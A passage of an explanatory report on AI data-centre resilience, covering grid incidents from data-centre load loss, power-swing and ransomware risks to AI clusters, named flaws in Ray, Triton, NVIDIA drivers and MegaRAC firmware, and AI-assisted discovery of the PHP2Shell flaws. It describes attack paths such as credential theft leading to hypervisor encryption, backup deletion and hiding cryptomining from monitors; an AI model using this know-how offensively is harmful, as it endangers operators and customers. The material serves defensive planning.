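At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. The line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it. The result, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, was six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the utility's protection systems cleared all of them correctly. During the faults, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

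About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres whose own equipment had moved them to backup power, as designed. The utility had not disconnected any of them. A battery UPS normally returns its load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. But at some data centres the equipment also counts disturbances, and after three in one minute it typically keeps the load on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

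A sudden loss of demand leaves generators producing more power than the grid is using, so they speed up and the frequency rises. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. In this case the frequency reached 60.047 Hz, less than 0.1% above normal, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports the voltage to lower it. NERC concluded that neither rise had threatened reliability. It was still concerned, because planners had prepared for losing large power stations but not for losing so much demand at once.

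On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to on-site generators after a routine transmission fault, according to PJM (2026), which operates the grid in Virginia and many other eastern states. It was the largest such event in PJM's history. PJM managed it safely but warned that losses this fast and large seriously threatened the grid. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by an Amazon Web Services engineer written when the estimate was just over 3 GW, put the loss at about 3% of PJM's demand. That is a larger share than the disturbance that started the simulated European blackout, although PJM is part of a much bigger interconnected grid, which helped absorb the loss.

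Both events began with faults on the grid, and neither involved a cyberattack. A hostile computing job could not have caused the same sequence, because it cannot reduce a whole region's voltage to a quarter of its normal level. The events are still relevant to an attack that stops an entire site. If Colossus 2 normally used 60% to 80% of its estimated IT power, a sudden shutdown, whether caused by an attack or an accident, would remove about 750 to 1,000 MW of computing load, at least half the 2024 loss.

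### New rules for large loads

Grid authorities now want data centres to stay connected when the voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal ("ride through"). On 4 May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven actions that companies that plan and run the grid should take, such as modelling how data centres respond to faults, testing new sites before they open, and installing recorders that capture fast electrical changes. The companies had to reply by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not carrying out the actions.

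Regulators and grid operators are introducing binding rules. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) ordered NERC to file reliability standards for large computing loads by the end of the year. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The draft standards described in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. Texas has moved faster. *PUCT Report* (2026), from the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, sets out ride-through rules that took effect on 1 August.

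| Measure | Who must act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC alert (May) | Grid companies | Replies compulsory, actions voluntary |
| Texas ride-through rules | Large computing loads in Texas | In force since 1 August |
| NERC standards | Computing loads of 50 MW or more, at 100 kV or above, as drafted in October | Proposal before FERC |
| PJM ride-through rules | Computing loads of 50 MW or more in PJM's region | Proposed to take effect on 16 January 2027 |

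PJM would give existing data centres at least a year to comply. It serves about 10 GW of these loads and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. Its proposal says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had been following them.

The rules require data centres to ride through faults, which, according to POWER Magazine's commentary, means letting the disturbance reach further into the building than current designs allow. Some equipment would need new firmware, and some existing sites may be unable to comply without design changes that take years. Grid planners also need detailed information about each site's UPS and relay settings, which they have to protect because an attacker could use it.

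These measures would make it less likely that a short disturbance, whatever its cause, disconnects many data centres from the grid at once. They are not aimed specifically at hostile jobs, and they do less to control power swings that a data centre creates itself.

### Ramp limits, power smoothing and storage

A ramp limit restricts how quickly a site's demand may change. Song and colleagues report a limit of 10 MW per minute in the Canadian province of Alberta and up to 60 MW per minute in Denmark. Increasing a site's load by 100 MW would therefore take at least ten minutes in Alberta, or 100 seconds in Denmark. PJM intends to develop ramp requirements after its ride-through rules.

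An operator can obey the limit by starting large jobs in stages, but it cannot stop a job from crashing. Storage has to cover the difference. If demand changes instantly by ΔP and the grid connection can change only at a rate r, the storage must absorb or supply an energy of

E = (ΔP)² / (2r)

For a 100 MW change, this is 8.3 MWh under Alberta's limit and 1.4 MWh under Denmark's. A battery that must absorb energy after a crash needs enough empty capacity, so the operator cannot keep it fully charged. Smoothing the rapid swings within a training run takes much less energy. Supplying 100 MW for one second takes 28 kWh, but the equipment must deliver all 100 MW almost immediately.

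Power smoothing reduces the swing at its source. According to Ji and colleagues, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA developed solutions that included software changes, smoothing inside the GPU and energy storage in the rack. For example, the GPU can change its power use gradually or keep using a minimum amount while it waits for data. If a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 90% of the time and 400 watts for the rest, a minimum of 800 watts would cut the swing from 600 watts to 200. It would also raise average use from 940 to 980 watts, so the operator would pay for about 4% more electricity without getting any more useful computing.

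Smoothing, limits on how quickly jobs may start, and power caps protect against a hostile customer only if the customer cannot turn them off. An intruder with administrator access might be able to disable all three, but capacitors in the power supplies would keep working whatever the scheduler did.

Detecting these attacks is harder than preventing them. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary monitoring averages out the fastest changes in power, and the rack-level meter they examined took only one reading a second. Sensors that measured electrical signals directly were much better at recognising the attack, but an operator would still have to distinguish hostile swings from those of legitimate training. Limiting the size of all swings avoids this problem.

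## What happens when ransomware reaches a data centre?

Ransomware that reaches a data centre's administration systems can encrypt hundreds of customers' servers in one night, often along with their backups. The main services can return within days if clean copies survive, but otherwise recovery can take weeks and some data may be lost permanently. No public case appears to involve a large AI training cluster. Operators could reinstall most of such a cluster's software, but they might permanently lose datasets and checkpoints. They may also shut down physical equipment that the ransomware hasn't infected if they can no longer monitor it.

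### From one login to every disk

A single stolen login can be enough to start an attack. In one attack that the security vendor Aviatrix summarised, the intruders used an external partner's login to enter through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote staff.

The first account intruders take over rarely has the permissions to encrypt a whole data centre, so they search the first machine for other people's passwords, use them to log in to more machines, and repeat this until they find an administrator's account. Security software may not detect the intruders, because the passwords are genuine. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Encrypted for Impact*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists valid accounts and stolen credentials among the ways ransomware spreads.

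At a hosting company, the most valuable targets are the servers that run virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. One physical server can run dozens of them for different customers. A program called a hypervisor divides the server among them and typically stores each virtual machine's disk as one large file. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can encrypt these files without logging in to any customer's machine, so the customer's passwords and antivirus software give no protection. The security company Rapid7 analysed a ransomware program called Kyber that has a version built for this kind of attack. That version encrypts the storage that holds the virtual disks and can also shut the virtual machines down.

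Attackers also try to stop the victim from recovering its systems. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Inhibit System Recovery*, they may delete or encrypt snapshots, which are saved states of virtual machines. If the backup system accepts the same administrator account as the other systems, they can encrypt the backups too.

An attacker who compromises a provider's management plane can take down many customers because it controls all their machines. Providers need this central control because staff could not maintain thousands of servers one at a time. In October 2026, attackers used a flaw in the virtual-machine manager of FirstVDS, a Russian hosting provider, to copy passwords and files from customers' servers, as Antoniuk reported in *Hackers steal customer data from major Russian hosting provider FirstVDS* (2026). The servers kept running, but intruders with that much access could probably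 have encrypted them.

Two weeks later, attackers did destroy data at Beget, one of Russia's largest hosting companies. They entered its management systems and ran scripts that erased virtual servers and cloud storage, according to *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget* (Antoniuk, 2026). This was not ransomware, because there was no decryption key that Beget could buy to recover the data. Beget lost every full-disk backup of its virtual servers, though copies of individual files survived, and staff had to inspect more than 1,000 servers by hand. Dedicated servers that customers managed themselves were working again within three days, which suggests that separate administration limited the damage.

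On 8 November, ransomware hit a third Russian provider, ESTT, and disrupted services across its cloud, according to The Moscow Times' *Cyberattack Disrupts Russian Web Hosting Provider ESTT* (2026). ESTT said the attackers had targeted its cloud management systems.

### Three attacks and their recoveries

| | ActiveCloud, Belarus | National data centre, Indonesia | CloudNordic, Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
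| Date | Disclosed 10 November 2026 | 20 June 2024 | 18 August 2023 |
| What the attackers encrypted | Parts of the cloud infrastructure | Government agencies' data | All server disks and both backup systems |
| Recovery | Main services back within three days of disclosure | 30 services after 19 days, 86 after 23 | New servers without the old data |
| Permanent loss | None announced | Total unclear | All data for most customers |

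ActiveCloud recovered fastest. The attack cut customers off from virtual servers, corporate email and the company's support channels (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ransomware attack on Belarusian cloud firm disrupts businesses for days*). It also affected a version of the cloud service sold with extra security protections. ActiveCloud restored key parts of its infrastructure within a day of disclosing the attack and its main services by Friday 13 November, although some customers still had trouble restoring their virtual machines. The company found no evidence of data theft. The quick recovery suggests that usable copies of the data survived, but ActiveCloud has not explained how it restored the data or how the attackers got in.

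The Danish hosting company CloudNordic lost its backups in a ransomware attack. SiliconANGLE's *Hosting provider CloudNordic loses customer data in ransomware attack* (2023) reports that the attack came while the company was moving servers from one data centre to another, and that some of these servers were already infected despite their security software. Cybersecurity Help's *A ransomware attack paralyzes Danish hoster CloudNordic, wipes all servers* reports that the attackers went from an infected machine to the central administration systems, and from there to the storage, the replication backup and the secondary backup.

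In a statement translated by LowEndBox, CloudNordic said the attackers had encrypted entire disks from its administration systems, and it had seen no sign that they read or copied customers' data. CloudNordic had two backup systems, but the attackers could reach both from the same place. Customers lost their data, and TechTarget quotes the company as saying that it could not recreate any more of it. CloudNordic set up new, empty web, mail and name servers. Its sister company AzeroCloud published an identical statement, and Data Center Dynamics' *Danish hosting firms lose all customer data in ransomware attack* cites Danish press reports that the attack affected hundreds of companies.

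When ransomware hit a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia, most of the data had no backup. The attack disrupted immigration, airport services and student registration. The head of the country's cybersecurity agency told parliament that 98% of the data in one of two compromised centres had not been backed up, according to Rappler's *Indonesia president orders audit of data centers after cyberattack* (2024). Backup capacity was available, but using it was optional and agencies had skipped it to save money. *Indonesia faces calls for transparency over data centre recovery* (Indra, 2024) reports that 43 of the 282 institutions (15%) had backups, which is compatible with the 98% figure if those institutions held little of the data.

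Officials first counted more than 230 affected agencies. After checking all 282 institutions that used the site, they lowered the count to 167, according to VOI's *Government Successfully Recovered 30 Public Services Impact Of PDNS 2 Ransomware* (2024). The attackers claimed to have encrypted several thousand terabytes, but nobody has confirmed this.

The government refused to pay the $8 million ransom. On 3 July, the attackers apologised and released a key for free. Dobberstein's *Ransomware scum who hit Indonesian government apologizes, hands over encryption key* (2024) reported that the key came as a file for ESXi, a common hypervisor. This suggests that the attackers had encrypted virtual-machine hosts. The communications ministry used the key to unlock six sets of data, but an official was unsure whether one key would unlock everything, according to GovInsider's *Hacker group gives decryption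 key to Indonesian Government*.

Recovery was slow even with a key. By 9 July, 30 services were working again. The government credited a "decryption strategy", but it was unclear whether this used the attackers' key, according to Reuters' *Indonesia Says It Has Begun Recovering Data After Major Ransomware Attack* (2024). Tempo's *86 Public Services in Indonesia Have Been Restored* (2024) put the total at 86 services across 16 institutions by 13 July. The government made backups compulsory and announced a standby site in Batam, an island about 1,300 kilometres from Surabaya.

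Victims who pay for a decryption key may still be unable to recover their files. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) describes ransomware that mistakenly and permanently destroys every file larger than 128 kilobytes. Decrypting such a file requires the key and four values called nonces, but the program discards three of the nonces, so even the attacker cannot recover the file. AI checkpoints would be far above this limit. Even if Reflection had divided each of its 7.7-terabyte checkpoints into 100,000 files, each file would have been almost 600 times the limit.

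### CyrusOne's ransomware incident and the later extortion claim

CyrusOne runs the Illinois data centre whose cooling failure stopped CME's markets in 2025. The company has also had two unrelated cyber incidents, only one of which involved ransomware.

In December 2019, ransomware encrypted devices in CyrusOne's managed-services division, which runs computer systems for customers. CyrusOne said in a press release that six customers' systems had become unavailable, and that most of these customers were served from its New York data centre (*Managed Service Division of CyrusOne Addresses Ransomware Incident*, TMCnet, 2019). The attack did not involve its colocation business, which rents space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own servers. That business had about 1,000 customers in 48 data centres (Korolov, *CyrusOne Confirms Ransomware Attack, Says Six Customers Affected*, 2019).

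Colocation gives tenants some protection from ransomware. The landlord normally has no administrator rights on the tenants' servers, so an intruder who steals the landlord's passwords cannot use them to encrypt their disks. The tenants still depend on the landlord's power and cooling.

In the second incident, in August 2026, a group called ShinyHunters demanded $13 million from CyrusOne and threatened to publish data it had stolen. There was no report of encryption or an outage. The group claimed to have 12.9 million customer-management records, along with floor plans, electrical diagrams, access logs and documents about the reliability of power and cooling. By 26 August, CyrusOne had not commented and the group had not released any samples, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider used by Microsoft*.

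ShinyHunters later published data that it said came from CyrusOne. *CyrusOne Data Breach*, a page on the leak-checking site Have I Been Pwned, reports that the data included about 373,500 email addresses, along with names, job titles and support tickets. It also mentions "other information related to the organisation's operations", but not floor plans or electrical diagrams. The release makes the theft of business records much more credible, but the claim about diagrams remains unproven. CyrusOne does not appear to have publicly confirmed either.

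If the diagrams are genuine, they could help someone plan a break-in or identify equipment that many customers share, though they would not give an attacker control of it. The damage would still be hard to reverse. *Data Center Operator CyrusOne Hit by $13 Million Extortion Demand* points out that a company can change passwords within hours but may need months to replace locks and redesign access zones across many sites.

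### What an AI cluster could rebuild

There is no public case of ransomware reaching an AI cluster, so its effects have to be inferred from attacks on hosting companies and from how these clusters work. The table assumes that the intruder has administrator rights over the whole cluster.

| Part of the cluster | Could the operator rebuild it? |
|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Yes, from saved settings, though users may have to resubmit jobs |
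| Identity service (accounts and permissions) | Yes, but staff must check every privileged account |
| Accelerator servers | Yes, by reinstalling a standard set of software |
| Shared storage | The system itself, but not its contents |
| Datasets | Partly, depending on their origin |
| Checkpoints of unfinished runs | Only from a surviving copy, or by repeating the training |
| Finished model files | Usually, if servers elsewhere hold copies |

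Large training clusters often run jobs directly on the accelerator servers, without virtual machines. Ransomware written for hypervisors might therefore not affect most of these servers. But the login servers, scheduler and identity service are often virtual machines on a few hosts. Encrypting those hosts could idle thousands of working accelerators, each at the hourly price given earlier.

In one respect, an AI cluster should be easier to restore than a hosting company's servers. Beget's staff had to inspect more than 1,000 servers that held different customers' data. Accelerator servers are nearly identical and should hold little data that isn't stored elsewhere, so the operator can erase them all and reinstall the same software. NVIDIA's example campus would have about 27,600 such servers at four GPUs each. At ten minutes per server, 50 technicians working by hand would need about 12 eight-hour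 shifts. Automatic installation could be much faster, but it relies on the management plane, which the operator would have to rebuild first.

Operators restore the identity service before almost everything else, because the other systems use it to check who should have access. An old backup may contain an account that the intruder created, and restoring that backup would let the intruder back in.

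The data would be harder to replace than the software. An operator can download public text again and repeat the filtering, which takes time and computing. Records of how people used a service, or ratings that the operator paid people to write, may be impossible to recreate. The operator can repeat a lost training run, but must pay for all the computing again.

Finished models are less exposed than checkpoints because every inference site needs a copy to answer requests. They are also smaller. In a common training set-up, a finished model takes two bytes per parameter, while a full checkpoint takes about 14 because it includes the optimiser's state. For a trillion-parameter model, the finished file would be about 2 terabytes and the checkpoint about 14. An operator that has only the finished file can continue training from it, but training may be unstable at first because the optimiser has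 to start afresh.

A training job that is already running might survive the first hours of an attack. Its accelerators hold the current parameters in memory, and some operators also keep recent checkpoints in the servers' ordinary memory. If the ransomware encrypts the shared storage, the copies in memory may be the only usable ones left. Cutting the power as a precaution would destroy them, so the operator should try to save them to clean storage first. But that means leaving the machines on while an intruder may still have access.

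### When operators stop equipment as a precaution

The best-known example of ransomware stopping physical operations is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May, the company found ransomware in its business computers. The attackers had entered through an old VPN account that required only a password. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the systems that ran the pipeline. But the company could not be sure of this at the time, so it shut the pipeline down to keep the attack from spreading. It began restarting the pipeline five days later, after drivers had emptied many petrol stations. Colonial paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool, which was so slow that the company also relied on its own backups.

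Operators may also shut down equipment because they can no longer see what it is doing. In February 2020, CISA described a ransomware attack on a natural gas compression facility. The malware had spread from the office network to Windows computers in the OT network, and staff lost live readings from some of the equipment. The attackers never gained control of the machinery, and its controllers were unaffected, but the operator still carried out an orderly shutdown that lasted about two days.

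A data centre could face the same decision. If ransomware encrypted the BMS's screens and databases, each pump and chiller would probably keep running under its own controller. Staff would have to walk round and read local displays, and might not notice a slowly failing pump until the chips began to throttle. A liquid-cooled AI hall gives staff much less time to respond than an air-cooled one, so its operator has more reason to reduce the load in advance.

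Ransomware confined to IT could create a similar problem at an AI data centre because some safety functions there depend on IT. In NVIDIA's procedure for leaks, the cluster manager helps shut down a leaking rack. If ransomware disabled the cluster manager, the BMS could still open the breakers and close the valves, but the rack would lose one of its protections. An operator might reasonably decide not to run at full power without it.

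The operator usually has alternatives to shutting down the entire site. It could disconnect the link between IT and OT, pause training, lower the accelerators' power caps and post staff beside the cooling equipment. These measures depend on local controllers that work without the link and on power caps that staff can still trust. Operators who have tested both beforehand can decide whether to shut down with more confidence than Colonial could.

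### Backups that an intruder cannot erase

A backup can restore data, but it can't shorten the time needed to remove the intruder or undo the theft of files. CloudNordic's experience also shows that a backup has to be out of the intruder's reach. A security executive quoted by Korolov therefore overstates the value of backup by calling it "the only 100 percent effective mitigator" of ransomware.

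An offline backup, such as a tape on a shelf, has no connection that an intruder could use. An unalterable backup stays online, but the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it before a set date. It is faster to restore than tape, but it depends on the storage software being secure, and the operator has to pay for the space until the date passes. Replication, which continuously copies changes to a second system, protects against a broken disk but does little against ransomware, because it can copy the encrypted files over the good ones. Operators therefore also need several older versions.

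Size is the main obstacle for AI companies. Copying S bytes over a link that carries B bits a second takes

t = 8S / B

| Data to copy | 10 Gbps link | 100 Gbps link |
|---|---|---|
| One 7.7-terabyte checkpoint | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One petabyte (1,000 terabytes) | 9 days | 22 hours |
| Ten petabytes | 93 days | 9 days |

These times are for a link that runs at full speed and carries no other traffic. Restoring the data takes at least as long as copying it, so a company with a perfect backup of its datasets could still wait more than a week to use them.

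Backing up every checkpoint would be wasteful. A job that saved 7.7 terabytes every 19 minutes would produce about 580 terabytes a day. Protecting one checkpoint a day takes 7.7 terabytes, or 54 terabytes for a week of copies, and limits the loss to about a day of training. The operator can still use frequent checkpoints on fast storage to recover from ordinary hardware failures. For datasets, it can protect the irreplaceable records and the programs that processed the rest, and accept that it may have to download public data again.

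**Separate administrator identities** stop one stolen password from giving an attacker access to everything. The accounts used to run the cluster should not be able to delete its backups, and the backup system should not rely on the cluster's identity service. Requiring a second person to approve large deletions would further limit the damage from a stolen account. These measures slow work and add accounts to manage, so staff may be tempted to reuse passwords or create shortcuts. Segmentation supports this separation, but temporary connections can undermine it, as CloudNordic's move between data centres shows.

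**Rehearsed rebuilds** reveal dependencies that are hard to spot in a written plan. The password for the backup system may be stored on a server that the attackers have encrypted, or the installation software may need an identity service that no longer exists. CloudNordic struggled to communicate with customers because it had lost its own systems, so contact lists and instructions need offline copies too. An AI company cannot easily stop a whole cluster to practise, but it can rebuild the scheduler and identity service on a few isolated servers, load a protected checkpoint and check that training resumes. This would show whether the backup works, though not how long 27,600 servers would take to reinstall.

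## Which software flaws expose the computing side of an AI cluster?

Attackers have taken over computing clusters through Ray, a framework that distributes AI jobs. They have also used a flaw in the firmware that switches servers on and off. Researchers have demonstrated serious flaws in inference servers, containers and accelerator drivers, but there is no public record of anyone using those flaws in an attack. Operators can fix most such flaws with an update, but installing it may interrupt a training run on thousands of machines. AI tools are shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit.

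### Five layers of software

The inference server loads a model onto the accelerators, passes it users' requests and returns its answers. In August 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz described three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that together let someone without an account run code on the server. An intruder could then copy the model, read users' prompts, alter the answers or stop the service. NVIDIA released a fix, and there were no reports of real attacks at the time. The same method would work on every other copy of the service the intruder could reach.

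An intruder who controls a job scheduler can start programs on every machine in the cluster. Ray does part of a scheduler's work by dividing a job among machines and running the pieces. It is used to train, serve and tune AI models, according to VentureBeat. Ray's developer, Anyscale, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, according to The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*. Ray's job interface did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run any program on the cluster. This flaw is CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

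Anyscale disputes that this is a flaw. According to Tenable, the company points out that Ray's documentation tells users to run it only inside a strictly controlled network. That is reasonable for a well-segmented data centre, but many users ignored the advice. The security company Oligo found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in late 2025, up from a few thousand in its first investigation, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. These servers were not necessarily compromised, and many may be small test machines.

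Oligo reported the first attacks, which it called ShadowRay, in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign in which hijacked clusters spread the attack to others. Several groups used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. One group spread its software through Ray's job-distribution features, and attackers limited their processor use and hid their GPU use from monitoring tools, according to SecurityWeek.

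Attackers who mine cryptocurrency want the cluster to keep running because they earn nothing when it stops. A more destructive intruder could use the same access to stop every job. Even hidden mining can disrupt training, since all the accelerators wait for the slowest one. Mining software that slowed one server by 10% could slow the whole job by nearly as much.

Cloud providers often run several customers' jobs on one server and separate them with containers. Each container has its own files and processes but shares the server's operating system. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs, and in 2025 Wiz found a flaw in it, CVE-2025-23266. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious container could use the flaw to escape and take full control of the server. An attacker could then read or change the data and models of every other customer on it. NVIDIA's advisory, quoted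 by The Hacker News (2025), also lists denial of service as a possible effect.

Wiz demonstrated this escape at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest. In July 2025, CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" but recorded no exploitation. The attacker must be able to run a container on the server, which a paying customer of a shared cloud can do but someone who only sends prompts to a model normally cannot. Providers can limit the damage by giving each customer a separate virtual machine or whole servers.

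The accelerator driver passes instructions from programs to the chip. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything on the machine. In October 2025, the French security company Quarkslab showed that a program without administrator rights could use two flaws in NVIDIA's Linux driver to read and change the kernel's memory. NVIDIA issued a fix. Containers give little protection against driver flaws, because the programs inside them use the same driver as everything else on the server.

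A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) operates below the operating system. Many server makers use AMI's MegaRAC firmware for the BMC. In March 2025, the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 that let an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. An intruder could then switch servers off, restart them endlessly or damage their firmware so that they no longer started. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in HPE's Cray XD670, a server built for eight GPUs.

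CISA added the MegaRAC flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025 but did not identify the victims. Malicious BMC firmware would be particularly hard to remove, because erasing a server and reinstalling its software leaves the firmware unchanged.

| Layer | Documented flaw | What an intruder could control | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Triton, three flaws | The model, prompts and answers on one server | None reported at disclosure |
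| Job scheduler | Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Jobs on the whole cluster | Yes, campaigns in 2024 and 2025 |
| Container | NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | One server and all its customers' jobs | None recorded by CISA in July 2025 |
| Accelerator driver | NVIDIA Linux driver, two flaws | One server's operating system | None reported at disclosure |
| BMC | AMI MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | A server's power and firmware | Yes, on CISA's list since June 2025 |

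Both flaws with known attacks let someone use a management service without logging in. An operator can block outsiders from such services with a firewall, even before a patch exists. The firewall offers less protection once an intruder is inside. Eclypsium found that an attacker could also reach the MegaRAC flaw from the server's own operating system, so a customer who escaped from a container might be able to attack the BMC. Whether the intruder could then reach other servers' BMCs would depend on how the operator had segmented the management network.

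### Why operators delay updates

An operator normally has to stop every program that uses an accelerator before updating its driver. New firmware often requires a restart as well. In an inference service, the operator can update one group of servers at a time, after sending the group no new requests and waiting for it to finish its current answers. If each group contains 5% of the servers and takes half an hour, the whole update takes ten hours and the service never loses more than 5% of its capacity.

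For a training run, the operator has to save a checkpoint, stop the whole job and update everything. Suppose this takes an hour on 10,000 GPUs. If the restart then takes ten minutes and a slow period wastes the equivalent of another 30, the job loses about 16,700 GPU-hours, worth $91,000 to $181,000 at the rental prices given earlier.

That is a large bill but a small part of the cost of a long run. Even if the operator did this every week, the job would lose only about 1% of its time, which is a weak reason to postpone a critical fix. Engineers have a better reason to hesitate, because a new driver may slow the job down or make it crash. When a run costs tens of millions of dollars, they may prefer to change nothing until it ends.

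Spare servers offer a compromise. Suppose a job uses 16 of the 18 servers in each rack and keeps two as spares. The operator can update the spares, swap them in the next time a fault interrupts the job, and then update the two servers they replaced. Eight interruptions would be enough to update the whole rack. At Reflection's rate of one every 4.7 hours, this would take about a day and a half and add little downtime. But the job would meanwhile run on a mixture of old and new software, which some driver updates may not allow.

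Firmware fixes also pass through more companies. AMI fixed the MegaRAC flaw in March 2025, but each server maker then had to adapt the fix to its own models and test it before operators could install it. CISA confirmed attacks using the flaw a little over three months after AMI's fix. Operators have good reason to test firmware carefully, because a failed update can leave a server unable to start until a technician repairs it.

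### Does a uniform fleet help the attacker or the defender?

Because an AI cluster's servers are nearly identical, an exploit that works on one should work on the rest. Servers in an ordinary data centre with many customers run a wider mix of programs and versions, so a single exploit may work on fewer of them.

Uniformity also helps defenders, who can test one patch and install it everywhere automatically. An operator could update 1% of the servers, watch them for a day and update the rest overnight. In a mixed data centre, administrators would first have to find every affected version, and they might miss a machine.

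Automatic updates can themselves disable computers, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Updating in stages would confine such a mistake to a few servers, but it would also leave the others vulnerable for longer. An intruder who controls the update system can also install malicious software on every server it manages. Operators can reduce this risk by making servers reject any update without a valid cryptographic signature.

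Whether uniformity helps the attacker or the operator therefore depends mainly on timing. Until a patch exists, it helps the attacker, and only segmentation and other barriers can limit the damage. After that, it helps an operator who has automated the updates and is willing to interrupt jobs. An operator who freezes the software for a two-month training run gives up that advantage.

### PHP2Shell and the race to repair

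On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws called PHP2Shell. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and the flaws could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw could corrupt memory if a request reached PHP's memory limit at a precise moment. PHP is not usually used to train AI models, but the episode shows how AI affects both finding and fixing flaws.

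*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an external audit pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. The maintainers knew of no way to run code through it and feared that a fix might break other software, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled. In August 2026, a review by AI companies raised the alarm. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the research team Calif built working exploits with the help of AI. According to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026), Wiz, which helped disclose the flaws, said that the most advanced models had made this substantially easier.

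OpenAI says AI found the problem before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). For the older flaw, AI helped mainly by proving that it was dangerous. That proof seems to have ended the maintainers' long disagreement, since the fix came about two months after the warning.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Information also leaked before the planned announcement, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that this was a precaution and does not mean that anyone had hacked those sites.

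The expected wave of break-ins had not arrived by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's monitoring had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. The only confirmed successes were 35 on decoy servers that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had deliberately configured to make the attack easier. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the intruders got in. A headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit as "ravaging" servers, which goes well beyond this evidence.

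Whittaker gives two reasons for the lack of damage. The maintainers had sent fixes privately to the largest web hosts before the announcement, and the flaws were difficult to exploit. However, one company, Trail of Bits, said it had an unreleased exploit that worked on standard PHP configurations. Private warnings should work well for AI data centres too, because a few companies run most of the largest ones. Difficulty of exploitation might protect them less. An exploit that worked on one PHP server could fail on another with different settings, but thousands of identical accelerator servers would not have such differences.

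On 19 November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims does not prove that it had, because the early fixes and shutdowns may have kept that number small.

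AI can produce reports of flaws faster than people can deal with them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws across every major operating system and web browser (Konrad, 2026, *Anthropic Is Warning About Future Cyber Risks*). At PHP, a small group of volunteers and contractors handles security reports. Someone has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Whittaker adds that reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

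AI also helps with repairs. Defenders used it to test the PHP fixes, according to Popular AI, and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises companies to automate some of the work of handling flaws while keeping people involved. Updates still have to wait until a cluster operator decides to stop a job and install them.

PHP2Shell is probably a minor threat to accelerator servers. Sanabria, a security practitioner, notes that PHP also runs in the web interfaces of many older products, and lists HPE's iLO server-management controller as one. He considers these products low-risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them. Ray and MegaRAC need the same protection.

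### How far Cathedral got into Anthropic

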